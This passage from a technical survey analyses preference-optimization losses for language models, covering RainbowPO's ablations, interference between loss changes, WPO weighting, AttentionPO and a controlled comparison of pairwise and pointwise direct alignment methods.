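Zhao and colleagues conclude from these runs that the changes are not independent in practice, and that mixing helps far more with length normalization than without it. Their evidence is the average over both judges and both kinds of win rate, which mixing raised by 1.59 with length normalization and by 0.04 without. However, the results differ by judge. Mixing and contextual scaling each add more when combined with length normalization if GPT-4 is the judge, but less if Llama is.

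The length correction does not explain this disagreement about mixing, because the judges also disagree on raw win rates, where mixing's interaction is +4.56 with GPT-4 and −0.86 with Llama. The correction does affect the results for the two changes that seem to interfere under both judges. On raw win rates, the margin's interaction becomes positive, at +1.45 with GPT-4 and +2.39 with Llama, and rejection sampling's shrinks to −0.62 and +0.02.

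Adding an SFT term with $\lambda=0.1$ to length-normalized DPO lowered its LC win rate by 4.37 points with GPT-4 and 0.95 with Llama. Zhao and colleagues report no run that adds the term to plain DPO, so it is unknown whether the effect depends on length normalization. The preferred answers in these pairs were the best of five that the model itself had written. A likely reason for the loss is that imitating these answers limits the improvement to roughly their level, while DPO can move the model past it. Similar losses on UltraFeedback's original answers could come from imitating weaker text from other models, but that explanation doesn't apply here. The loss may also depend on the strength of the term, for which the hyperparameter list gives only one value.

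### How uncertain the interactions are

Zhao and colleagues report standard errors of about 0.75 points for GPT-4's LC win rates, which reflect the limited number of test prompts. An interaction combines four scores, so if the errors are independent, its standard error is $\sqrt4\times0.75=1.5$ points. The true figure is probably somewhat smaller because all four models answered the same 805 prompts.

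Variation between training runs adds to this, and Zhao and colleagues report each configuration only once. If runs vary here by the standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.7 points that Zhou and colleagues measured, an interaction has a standard error of 1.8 to 3.7 points. The largest interaction, +4.88 for mixing, is then 1.3 to 2.7 standard errors from zero, and the other three with GPT-4 are not distinguishable from zero.

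Both judges scored the same trained models, so chance differences in training can't explain why their results for mixing differ. The two interactions differ by 7.2 points, which is more than three times the error from the test prompts if the Llama scores are about as precise as GPT-4's. The two judges' scores therefore seem to depend on different features of the answers, and an interaction that appears in only one judge's scores is weak evidence about quality.

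The four interactions are also not four separate pieces of evidence, because each uses the same scores for plain and length-normalized DPO. If plain DPO's score happened to be 2 points too low, all four interactions would be 2 points too low as well. There is a second DPO run to check this with. It differs only in its warm-up schedule and scored 43.65 with GPT-4 and 60.13 with Llama. Using it as the plain DPO score gives:

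| Change | Interaction, GPT-4 | Interaction, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Reference mixing | +6.65 | 0.00 |
| Contextual scaling | +4.16 | +0.58 |
| Margin | +0.45 | +0.74 |
| Rejection sampling | −0.27 | +0.93 |

Replacing a single score removes almost every sign of interference. However, this table isn't a better estimate, because it mixes two schedules.

### Building RainbowPO and taking it apart

Zhao and colleagues then added the changes one after another and afterwards removed each change from the complete method:

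| Training | GPT-4, LC | Llama, LC | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.88 | 57.78 | 2,169 |
| with length normalization | 44.27 | 61.37 | 1,942 |
| with reference mixing as well | 47.45 | 61.91 | 1,890 |
| with a new warm-up schedule as well | 48.52 | 63.37 | 1,919 |
| with contextual scaling as well (RainbowPO) | 51.66 | 63.94 | 1,878 |
| RainbowPO without reference mixing | 50.52 | 64.64 | 1,886 |
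| RainbowPO without contextual scaling | 48.52 | 63.37 | 1,919 |
| RainbowPO without length normalization | 45.68 | 57.43 | 2,108 |

With GPT-4 as judge, each change added raised the score, and removing any one of them lowered it. Length normalization mattered most. Removing it lowered the score by 6.0 points with GPT-4 as judge and 6.5 with Llama.

The measured gain from mixing depends on when it is added. It raised the score by 3.18 points right after length normalization, but removing it from the complete method lowered the score by only 1.14, about one standard error of the difference between two scores. With Llama as the judge, the model without mixing scored higher, 64.64 to 63.94. For contextual scaling, the order effect was reversed with GPT-4 as the judge. It added 1.65 points right after length normalization and 3.14 as the last step. Greedy tuning makes these results harder to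 interpret, because each change was tested with settings that suited the earlier ones.

Whether RainbowPO's gain exceeds the sum of the changes' separate effects also depends on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, the separate effects of the three changes on plain DPO sum to −0.05 points, but RainbowPO beats the DPO run with the same warm-up schedule by 8.0. With Llama as the judge, the separate effects sum to +8.8, and RainbowPO beats the same DPO run by 3.8.

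The most surprising result comes from the run without length normalization, which combines mixing and contextual scaling. Each of these changes had lowered GPT-4's score when added alone to plain DPO, but together they scored 2.0 points above DPO with the same warm-up. Llama's scores showed the reverse, rising with each change alone but falling 2.7 points below DPO with both. Interactions among three changes could produce this pattern, as could noise or a poor choice of $\beta$ after length normalization was removed. One run per configuration is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

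### The warm-up schedule

One step in the stack leaves the loss unchanged. During warm-up, the learning rate rises gradually from near zero to its full value. The earlier runs used the first 10 percent of training for this, and the later runs used 150 steps. Three losses have results under both schedules:

| Loss | GPT-4, 10 percent | GPT-4, 150 steps | Llama, 10 percent | Llama, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
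| DPO | 41.88 | 43.65 | 57.78 | 60.13 |
| Length normalization and mixing | 47.45 | 48.52 | 61.91 | 63.37 |
| Length normalization and contextual scaling | 45.92 | 50.52 | 61.88 | 64.64 |

The new schedule added an average of 2.5 points with GPT-4 and 2.2 with Llama. With GPT-4, this is as much as length normalization added to plain DPO. The effect on individual losses ranged from 1.1 to 4.6 points, although the settings within each row appear to be otherwise identical.

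How much the schedule changed depends on the batch size. With about 60,000 pairs and batches of 128, three epochs take roughly 1,400 steps, so a 10 percent warm-up would last 140 steps and the two schedules would be almost the same. The differences in the table would then mostly reflect chance variation between runs. With batches of 32, a 10 percent warm-up would last about 560 steps, and the shorter warm-up could have a real effect. Both possibilities weaken the claims about individual changes, because either the results depend heavily on a setting unrelated to the loss, or repeating a run can move a score by more than most of the changes did.

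### Against tuned DPO and SimPO

The comparison with other methods gives DPO and SimPO the new schedule too:

| Method, three epochs | GPT-4, LC | GPT-4, raw | Llama, LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.65 | 43.94 | 60.13 |
| SimPO | 48.40 | 44.57 | 60.90 |
| RainbowPO | 51.66 | 47.92 | 63.94 |

If run-to-run variation is in the range that Zhou and colleagues measured, the difference between two methods has a standard error of 1.3 to 2.6 points. Such variation is unlikely to explain RainbowPO's 8.0-point lead over DPO, but it could explain the 3.3-point lead over SimPO.

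SimPO is RainbowPO with $\alpha=0$ and no contextual scaling, so RainbowPO's lead over SimPO can be split between mixing and scaling. With GPT-4 as judge, SimPO scored 48.40, length normalization with mixing scored 48.52, and adding contextual scaling raised the score to 51.66, so nearly all of the lead came from scaling. With Llama as judge, mixing contributed 2.5 points and scaling 0.6. Mixing gained 3.18 points over length-normalized DPO, but GPT-4 scored a quarter-strength reference about the same as no reference. The gain may therefore come from weakening the reference rather than from combining two kinds of information.

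SimPO might also have scored higher with different hyperparameters. Zhao and colleagues ran it with $\beta=10$ and $\gamma=0.1$, which corresponds to a margin of 0.1 or 1 in SimPO's notation, depending on how their code defines $\gamma$. The SimPO paper uses a margin of 3 at the same $\beta$ for one of its Llama 3 setups. It also reports an LC win rate of 53.7 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, higher than RainbowPO's. But the starting model also scored 3 points higher there than in the RainbowPO paper, so the results aren't directly comparable.

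After a single epoch, RainbowPO and SimPO are practically tied:

| Method, one epoch | GPT-4, LC | Llama, LC | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.95 | 55.46 | 1,989 |
| IPO | 34.80 | 52.67 | 1,956 |
| KTO | 35.61 | 55.94 | 1,876 |
| CPO | 31.89 | 53.33 | 2,155 |
| ORPO | 22.91 | 48.41 | 1,914 |
| SimPO | 47.96 | 61.94 | 1,730 |
| RainbowPO | 48.08 | 61.36 | 1,683 |

RainbowPO leads by 0.12 points with GPT-4 as judge and trails by 0.58 with Llama. Both methods score about 10 points higher than DPO with GPT-4 as judge, and the main feature they share is length normalization. ORPO also normalizes for length, but it scored the same as the starting model. ORPO and CPO, the two lowest-scoring methods with GPT-4 as judge, both include an SFT term and have no reference model.

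Training for three epochs instead of one raised RainbowPO's score by 3.6 points, while SimPO's hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also trained RainbowPO for one to four epochs with the settings chosen for three, and it scored 46.36, 50.88, 51.66 and 50.61. They call three epochs the best choice, but the scores for two, three and four epochs differ by at most about one point.

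### Which findings hold up

Length normalization gave the most consistent gain. Adding it to plain DPO raised all four scores, and removing it from RainbowPO lowered all four. The size of the gain is less certain because the learning rate changed too. Ai2, the institute behind Tülu 3, also uses a length-normalized loss by default in its DPO training code. The code precomputes the reference's log-probabilities as well, so a reference like RainbowPO's doesn't have to stay in memory.

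The complete method's lead over DPO also holds under both judges. Neither the squared link nor the SFT term showed any sign of helping in this setup. The evidence for mixing and contextual scaling is weaker, and only GPT-4's scores support the claim that they work especially well with length normalization. Tuning may have inflated those scores, since the sweeps over $\alpha$ and the sampling temperature report only GPT-4's scores, on the same 805 prompts used for the final results. If five settings were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the five would exceed the average by about 1.2 points by chance.

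These results all come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one chat benchmark, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. RainbowPO trains at a learning rate of 1e-6, and at that rate SimPO lowered the same model's score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, by 21 points. A chat benchmark would not show a similar loss in RainbowPO.

### Six changes for image models

*Diffusion-RainbowPA* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) later applied the same strategy to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. It combines six changes to Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for these models. It calibrates the preference signal, adds a margin and an SFT-like term, and treats preferences separately at different denoising steps. To limit overfitting, it also uses Identical Preference Alignment and a constraint based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, an alternative to the KL divergence. In the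 paper's ablations, every change improved the results.

This supports the idea that several changes to DPO can work together, but not RainbowPO's combination, because none of the six changes is length normalization, reference mixing or contextual scaling. Two of them, the margin and the SFT-like term, resemble changes that failed to help on Llama 3. An ablation in which every component helps also doesn't establish synergy, because the combined gain can still be smaller than the sum of the gains from each component alone.

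## Why changes that look independent interfere

One can set each part of the general loss separately, but the gains from changing two parts often do not add up. Two changes interfere when their combined gain is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. At least four mechanisms can cause this. Experiments support two of them, in which one change alters the effective $\beta$ of another or removes the problem that the other solves. The other two, a doubled threshold and opposing gradients, follow from the formulas, but nobody has run the matched test linking them to a drop in scores.

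### Two changes to one threshold

Length-normalized DPO with an added margin has the loss

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta g_\theta-\beta g_{\text{ref}}-\gamma\big)$$

A pair's weight falls below one half once $\beta g_\theta$ exceeds $\beta g_{\text{ref}}+\gamma$. The reference model already sets a threshold for each pair, and the margin $\gamma$ shifts it.

The second shift adds little information. At the start of training $g_\theta=g_{\text{ref}}$, so $\gamma=0.5$ raises every pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.62, much as a higher learning rate would. In SimPO, which has no reference, the margin also changes the pairs' relative weights. If $\beta=2$ and the SFT model's per-token gaps on two pairs are +0.5 and −0.5, their initial weights without a margin are 0.27 and 0.73, a ratio of 2.7. With $\gamma=1.6$ they are 0.65 and 0.93, a ratio of 1.4.

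For IPO's squared link, which contains a target gap of its own, the overlap is exact. Write $z$ for the scaled gap and $c=1+2\gamma$. Then

$$\Big(z-\tfrac12-\gamma\Big)^2=c^2\Big(\frac{z}{c}-\tfrac12\Big)^2$$

A margin of 0.5 gives $c=2$, which is the same as halving $\beta$ and multiplying the loss by four. A margin therefore adds nothing to IPO once $\beta$ and the learning rate have been tuned.

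The scores fit this account. Removing the margin hurt SimPO, while Zhao and colleagues found that adding one to DPO hurt, with or without length normalization. But these results come from different papers and models, and the tables in *RainbowPO* include no SimPO run without the margin. The doubled threshold is only a plausible explanation.

### Several changes rescale beta

With length normalization and contextual scaling together, the loss multiplies each token's log-ratio by

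$$\beta_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\phi(x)\,\beta}{|y|}$$

Suppose that $\beta=10$, that the contextual factor ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and that answers have 200 to 400 tokens. The last column shows how far apart the total log-ratios of two equally long answers must move before the pair's weight falls to 0.12:

| Tokens per answer | Contextual factor | Multiplier per token | Log-ratio gap at weight 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
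| 200 | 1.5 | 0.075 | 27 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 80 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 0.0375 | 53 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.0125 | 160 |

The multiplier can vary sixfold because length changes it by up to a factor of two and context by up to a factor of three. It covers the full range if long answers are also the unpredictable ones, as in creative writing. For long, predictable text such as code, the two factors partly cancel. The best $\beta$ for the combination therefore depends on how length and predictability are related in the dataset, which can't be learned by tuning each change separately.

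A change can raise or lower scores solely because it rescales the effective $\beta$. In the *Tulu 3* runs with equal learning rates and epochs, length-normalized DPO scored 8.4 points below DPO at $\beta=2$ and 0.5 points above it at $\beta=15$. This is experimental evidence for one change only. Combined changes certainly rescale $\beta$ too, but how much of any measured interaction this explains is unknown. Some methods have no $\beta$ to adjust, and *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) adds one to ORPO to compare it more evenly with the others.

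### Attention-based token weights

Token weights also change $\beta$, separately for each token. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* combined such weights with length normalization and got worse results on two of three benchmarks.

The method, AttentionPO, gets its weights from the model that it is about to train:

1. The model reads the prompt and both answers, without the preference label, and names the better answer with a single token, "A" or "B".
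2. The code reads off how much attention this verdict token pays to each token of the two answers in the model's last layer. (Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one.)
3. The model judges the pair again with the answers in reverse order, and the code averages the two sets of weights.
4. The code rescales the weights $a_t$ so that they add up to one within each answer.

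The score of an answer is then

$$s(x,y)=\beta\,|y|\sum_t a_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The factor $|y|$ keeps the average weight at one, as in DPO. Language models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, so the method resets that token's weight to the average. It needs two extra forward passes per pair and no additional model.

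The weights are very uneven. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the largest weight in an answer averages 0.09 and answers average about 360 tokens, so the top token counts roughly 33 times as much as a typical one. Words such as "Yes", "No" and "False" get some of the largest weights, as do the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't". The paper proves a bound on how far the resulting policy can be from the true optimum, and the bound is small if the weights are nearly equal. With weights this uneven, the bound far exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, so it doesn't show that the trained models are close to the optimum.

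The experiments used UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Training | Base: LC win rate | Base: MT-Bench | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: LC win rate | Instruct: MT-Bench | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.2 | 5.47 | 9.9 | 33.6 | 6.78 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 22.9 | 6.54 | 38.5 | 49.0 | 6.73 | 54.0 |
| SimPO | 32.3 | 6.13 | 47.0 | 56.8 | 6.51 | 54.9 |
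| AttentionPO | 21.6 | 6.52 | 49.7 | 60.8 | 7.19 | 52.1 |

"Base" is a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, and "Instruct" is Meta's instruction-tuned version. AttentionPO beat DPO by 12 points of LC win rate on the Instruct model and by 11 points on Arena-Hard on the Base model. On the other benchmarks, it was ahead only on MT-Bench with the Instruct model. The DPO and SimPO models are published checkpoints, while AttentionPO was tuned over four values of $\beta$, so some of the difference may come from the training recipe.

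The gain depends on which model supplies the attention. Training the Instruct model with the base model's attention weights gave an LC win rate of 48.5, about the same as DPO's. Training the base model with the Instruct model's weights raised its LC win rate from 21.6 to 27.0 and its Arena-Hard score from 49.7 to 58.2. Combining attention from all layers worked worse than using the last layer. Asking the Instruct model to write out importance scores for parts of each answer gave the best Arena-Hard score, 61.4, but a lower LC win rate and MT-Bench score than attention. That run used only about 10,000 pairs, because the model often failed to reproduce the answers it was scoring.

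The length-normalization trial removed the factor $|y|$ and raised $\beta$ from 0.005 to 2. On the Instruct model, the LC win rate rose slightly, from 60.8 to 62.0, but MT-Bench fell from 7.19 to 6.79 and Arena-Hard from 52.1 to 44.6. Both falls are much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations of AttentionPO, whose 95 percent intervals were ±0.09 and ±0.7. Those evaluations used the same trained model, so they don't show how much the scores would change with a second training run.

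The paper raised $\beta$ to 2 because removing $|y|$ weakens the constraint, and it suggests that scores may have fallen because the loss now maximizes the average reward per token instead of the total. A general drop in the effective $\beta$ is an unlikely cause, since dividing 2 by the average length of about 361 tokens gives 0.0055, close to the original 0.005. But the two values are close only for pairs of about average length. The effective $\beta$ is four times the original at 100 tokens and two fifths of it at 1,000 tokens. The paper also reports only one $\beta$ for the normalized version.

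I find the average-reward explanation weak, because it applies equally to length-normalized DPO without token weights, which did better than DPO in *RainbowPO*. Another possible explanation is that the model gave shorter answers. That would fit the raw win rate falling from 58.3 to 55.7 while the length-corrected rate rose, but the paper doesn't give the length of this model's answers. The comparison also lacks a run with length normalization and no token weights, so we can't tell whether the two changes interfere or whether normalization does badly in this setup on its own.

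### Opposing gradients

Adding an SFT term with coefficient $\lambda$ to DPO gives the two answers' log-probabilities these pushes:

$$\text{preferred: }\;\beta\,\sigma(-z)+\lambda,\qquad\text{dispreferred: }\;-\beta\,\sigma(-z)$$

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the SFT term contributes nothing to the gradient on the dispreferred answer. As the gap $z$ grows, the preference term's gradient shrinks but the SFT term's does not. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.05$, the SFT term makes up half of the gradient on the preferred answer at $z=0$, 81 percent at $z=2$ and 99 percent at $z=5$.

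The DPO and SFT terms both raise the probability of preferred answers, but they can push the frequency of a trait in opposite directions. In the earlier example, 30 percent of preferred answers show their working, compared with 20 percent of the rejected answers and of the reference model's answers. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ raises the model's share to 98 percent. An SFT term is minimized at 30 percent, so above that share it pulls the model back.

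We can calculate where the two forces balance. If the preferred and rejected answers are independent, 24 percent of pairs favor an answer with working over one without, and 14 percent favor the reverse. With $p$ for the model's share and $h$ for the change in its log-odds since the start of training, the balance is

$$\beta\big[0.24\,\sigma(-\beta h)-0.14\,\sigma(\beta h)\big]=\lambda\,(p-0.3)$$

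| SFT coefficient $\lambda$ | Share of answers that show their working |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.005 | 79% |
| 0.05 | 38% |

A coefficient of 0.05, which only matches DPO's initial push on the preferred answer, cancels most of the change DPO would have made. This is harmful if users want to see the working, but useful if DPO would otherwise exaggerate a trait, as in the experiment by Geng and colleagues where the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

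This conflict could explain why an SFT term lowered the LC win rate of length-normalized DPO in *RainbowPO*, but the evidence is weak. Zhao and colleagues used $\beta=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$, and the SFT term's strength at those settings depends on whether their code sums or averages log-probabilities. If it sums them, as their formula does, the SFT gradient on a 300-token answer starts out six times as large as the preference gradient, but if it averages them, the SFT gradient starts out only 2 percent as large. They also didn't measure whether the two gradients pointed in opposite directions during training.

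### A problem solved twice

A correction doesn't help if another change has already removed the error it targets. For example, on a Mistral base model, the length correction SamPO improved DPO but not SimPO, which already corrects for length by averaging log-probabilities over tokens.

The same should happen when WPO's weights meet answers that the model wrote itself. The weights reduce the influence of answers that the current model would be unlikely to produce. By default, Zhou and colleagues compare each token's probability with the expected probability of a sampled token:

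$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Suppose that at every position the model chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The denominator in WPO's weight, the sum of the squared probabilities, is then 0.46. A long answer sampled from the model gets a weight of about 0.89, while an answer that always uses the least likely token gets 0.22. The model's own answers therefore get nearly equal weights, so training on them with WPO is almost the same as training with DPO.

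Zhou and colleagues ran something close to a direct test. They compared DPO and WPO on UltraFeedback's answers, which came from other models, and on a hybrid dataset built from five answers by the model itself and one by GPT-4 Turbo for each prompt. The table gives LC win rates averaged over five training runs:

| Model and data | DPO | WPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct, other models' answers | 28.2 | 33.8 | 5.6 |
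| Llama 3 Instruct, hybrid | 44.2 | 45.8 | 1.6 |
| Mistral base, other models' answers | 20.6 | 24.4 | 3.8 |
| Mistral base, hybrid | 37.9 | 42.0 | 4.1 |

The interaction is −4.0 points on Llama (standard error 1.0, calculated from the spread between runs) and +0.3 on Mistral (standard error 1.2). The Llama result is the best-replicated sign of interference in this literature, but it does not appear on Mistral. One possible reason for the difference is that the hybrid dataset accepted only answers rated 5 or 6 as preferred. Mistral's own answers were weaker, so more of its preferred answers may have come from GPT-4 Turbo, which would leave WPO with more to correct.

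The pattern is different for math. On GSM8K, WPO with Llama scored 2.7 points below DPO when trained on other models' answers and 8.4 points below it when trained on hybrid data. With Mistral, the same change in data took WPO from 2.4 points above DPO to 1.4 below. Both interactions are negative, although Zhou and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for this test.

Applying the weights to other losses on Mistral raised the LC win rate by 4.4 points for IPO and 6.2 for KTO, but by only 0.4 for SimPO. The small gain for SimPO might be another overlap, but the SimPO and KTO baselines are published models, so those two gains also include the effect of any change in the training recipe.

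It is also unclear whether WPO works by correcting for off-policy data. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that WPO's weights would be a proper correction only if the SFT model gave all answers the same probability. The weights still improved DPO consistently in that paper's experiments. Zhou and colleagues found that weighting pairs by the rejected answer's probability alone worked about as well as the full weight, while using the preferred answer's probability alone usually did worse than DPO. The benefit may therefore come from doing less to lower the probability of rejected answers that are already improbable. On-policy data would provide only part of this benefit, because a rejected answer can become improbable during training even if the model wrote it.

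The overlap may also vary by task, since *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that training on a model's own answers helped in math and coding but hurt in creative writing and personal recommendations.

### A test that separates interference from poor tuning

To test two changes A and B, one trains four versions of the model: with neither change, with A, with B and with both. Each version needs its own search over $\beta$ and the learning rate. If $S$ is the score of a version at its best settings, the interaction is

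$$I=S_{AB}-S_A-S_B+S_0$$

If $I$ is clearly negative after this tuning, the changes interfere. If it is negative only when all four versions share the same $\beta$ and learning rate, the problem was poor tuning. The search already includes the shared settings, so the second comparison needs no additional configurations.

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* sets a reasonable standard for the search: at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates per method, which makes at least 24 runs. The winning settings then need to be retrained with new random seeds and tested on a separate set of prompts. Otherwise, if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, luck would raise the top score among 24 equally good settings by about 1.9 points.

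Five fresh runs, the number Zhou and colleagues used, bring the total to 29 per version. At the run-to-run variation they measured, the interaction would have a standard error of 0.4 to 1.5 points. Their runs took about 1.5 hours for Mistral and 4 hours for Llama 3 on eight H100 GPUs, which gives these costs without evaluation:

| Design | Versions | Training runs | Days, Mistral 7B | Days, Llama 3 8B |
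|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two changes | 4 | 116 | 7 | 19 |
| Seven changes, alone and in pairs | 29 | 841 | 53 | 140 |
| Seven changes, all combinations | 128 | 3,712 | 232 | 619 |

These figures assume that the changes have no settings of their own. If each has one, such as $\gamma$ or $\lambda$, with three values to try, testing two changes takes 404 runs and testing all combinations of seven takes about 394,000. The measured benefit of WPO's weights can also depend on when training stops. On Mistral, DPO's scores dropped sharply after two epochs, while WPO's held steady for five.

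Tuning accounts for 96 of the 116 runs in the two-change design, so a smaller search would save the most runs. The formula for $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ predicts roughly where the best $\beta$ will lie after a change. Searching three values of $\beta$ around that prediction and two learning rates would cut the total to 44 runs. For Llama 3, this would take about a week on one eight-GPU machine, so many research groups could properly test a single pair of changes.

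## Comparisons of whole methods under equal conditions

Testing even two changes properly takes dozens of training runs, so most controlled studies compare whole published methods. Such a comparison can show whether a method beats DPO when both get the same data, starting model and tuning, but not which part of the method helps. In one large 2026 study, tuned methods mostly matched DPO or did worse. In another, no variant was significantly better than DPO, but the statistical test could have detected only very large gains.

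### One pipeline for eight methods

The more thorough study is *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (ICML 2026). It compares four pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and aligned supervised fine-tuning, or ASFT). Most of these methods start from an SFT model, but ORPO and ASFT combine imitation and preference training in one stage. As published, these two therefore differ from DPO in both pipeline and loss.

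ASFT uses the same odds as ORPO but scores each answer separately. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the geometric means of the two answers' token probabilities, its preference loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}=-\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)$$

ORPO's preference loss equals this plus one more term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}}+\log\big[p_w(1-p_l)+p_l(1-p_w)\big]$$

Gorbatovski and colleagues infer that ORPO's preference loss already contains an imitation term, $-\log p_w$, which would make the separate SFT term redundant. The inference is weak because another term in that loss offsets the imitation term, so raising both answers' log-odds by the same amount leaves the preference loss unchanged.

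Their experiment is more convincing. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured the LC win rate:

| Starting model | SFT term in the loss | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | yes | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| SFT | yes | 13.4 | 11.4 |
| SFT | no | 24.1 | 16.4 |

Removing the SFT term added 10.7 points to ORPO and brought it level with DPO, which reached 23.4 from the same SFT model. The search never weighted the preference loss more heavily than the SFT term, and equal weights worked best for the one-stage versions, so a larger weight on the preference loss might have closed part of the gap.

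The second change was to multiply the log-odds by a tunable $\beta$, which the original methods fix at 1. On Llama 3.1 8B, tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's LC win rate by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. On Reddit summaries with Llama 3.2 3B, it raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4, to 87 percent.

### Scores after tuning

For the main chat comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then trained it on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The math runs used Qwen 2.5 models and about 53,000 pairs of worked solutions. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates for most methods. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days.

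The table shows each method's best result. The summary column gives wins against the dataset's own summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. The math columns give average accuracy on six tests with checkable answers.

| Method | Summaries, Llama 3B | LC win rate, Llama 3B | LC win rate, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Math, Qwen 7B | Math, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
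| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

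They conclude that tuned methods perform about as well as DPO or worse. On Llama 8B, the other three pairwise methods scored 0.8 to 1.4 points higher than DPO in LC win rate, but each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points from the choice of prompts alone. SimPO's lead of 2.5 points on Arena-Hard is larger, though the confidence intervals overlap. DPO had the highest math average at both sizes, with ORPO nearly tied at 14B.

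ORPO's first place in LC win rate also depends on a single good configuration. Its three best runs averaged 25.7, compared with 26.2 for DPO, 27.0 for SimPO and 27.1 for IPO.

The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is clearer. On Llama 8B, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks, and the group averages differed by about 5 points. The same ordering held on math with Qwen 14B and on Mistral 7B, although on Mistral SimPO led Cal-DPO by only 0.6 points of LC win rate. The groups overlapped on the 3B model and on math with Qwen 7B.

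Eight methods can form two groups of four in 70 ways, and on Llama 8B the split between pairwise and pointwise methods gave the largest difference. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or about 0.014, the smallest this test can produce. The test doesn't measure variation between training runs, since each configuration ran only once.

Uneven tuning probably doesn't explain why the pointwise methods scored lower. On Llama 8B, DPO and IPO were each tried with 18 configurations, SimPO with 7 and ORPO with 24, while the pointwise methods had 24 to 36. Trying more configurations gives more chances of a lucky score, so the imbalance favored the pointwise methods. The range of learning rates is a more serious concern. Three of the four pointwise methods did best at the lowest rate tested, so even lower rates might have improved them further.

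In the same sweep, methods that used a reference model lost less quality when the learning rate was high relative to $\beta$, but their best scores were no higher. DPO and IPO, which both use a reference model, also did better than the other methods when the SFT stage used only 1 to 5 percent of UltraChat. With 5 to 10 percent, most methods reached at least 95 percent of the score they got with the full dataset.

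### Why pairwise losses might work better

The eight methods differ in other ways besides whether they compare answers, so the clearest evidence on the effect of comparison comes from pairs of losses that score answers the same way. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds, but only ORPO compares answers. ORPO led ASFT by 7.4 points in LC win rate on Llama 8B, 0.6 points on math with Qwen 7B and 2.0 points with Qwen 14B.

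Gorbatovski and colleagues ran two more matched tests on math, with scores from AlphaPO and from a forward-KL version of f-DPO:

$$s_{\text{AlphaPO}}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big(1-\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{-\alpha/|y|}\Big),\qquad s_{\text{forward KL}}=-\beta\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

AlphaPO's score approaches SimPO's as $\alpha$ goes to zero. With AlphaPO, the pairwise version led the pointwise version by 0.2 points at 7B and 2.4 at 14B. With forward KL, it led by 0.3 and 0.9. Both scores are at most zero, which puts the pointwise version at a disadvantage. Its loss for the preferred answer is $-\log\sigma(s_w)$, which pushes the score up with a weight of $1-\sigma(s_w)$. If $s_w$ can't be positive, this weight never falls below one half, however probable the answer is. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between two scores, so the offset cancels. The comparison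 between ORPO and ASFT is fairer because they use log-odds, which can be positive or negative.

Their explanation for the gap is that answers to some prompts get higher scores on average than answers to others, which they call prompt-specific bias. A pairwise loss ignores this bias. For ASFT with $\beta=1$, adding a small amount to both answers' scores changes the loss at the rate

$$\sigma(s_w)+\sigma(s_l)-1$$

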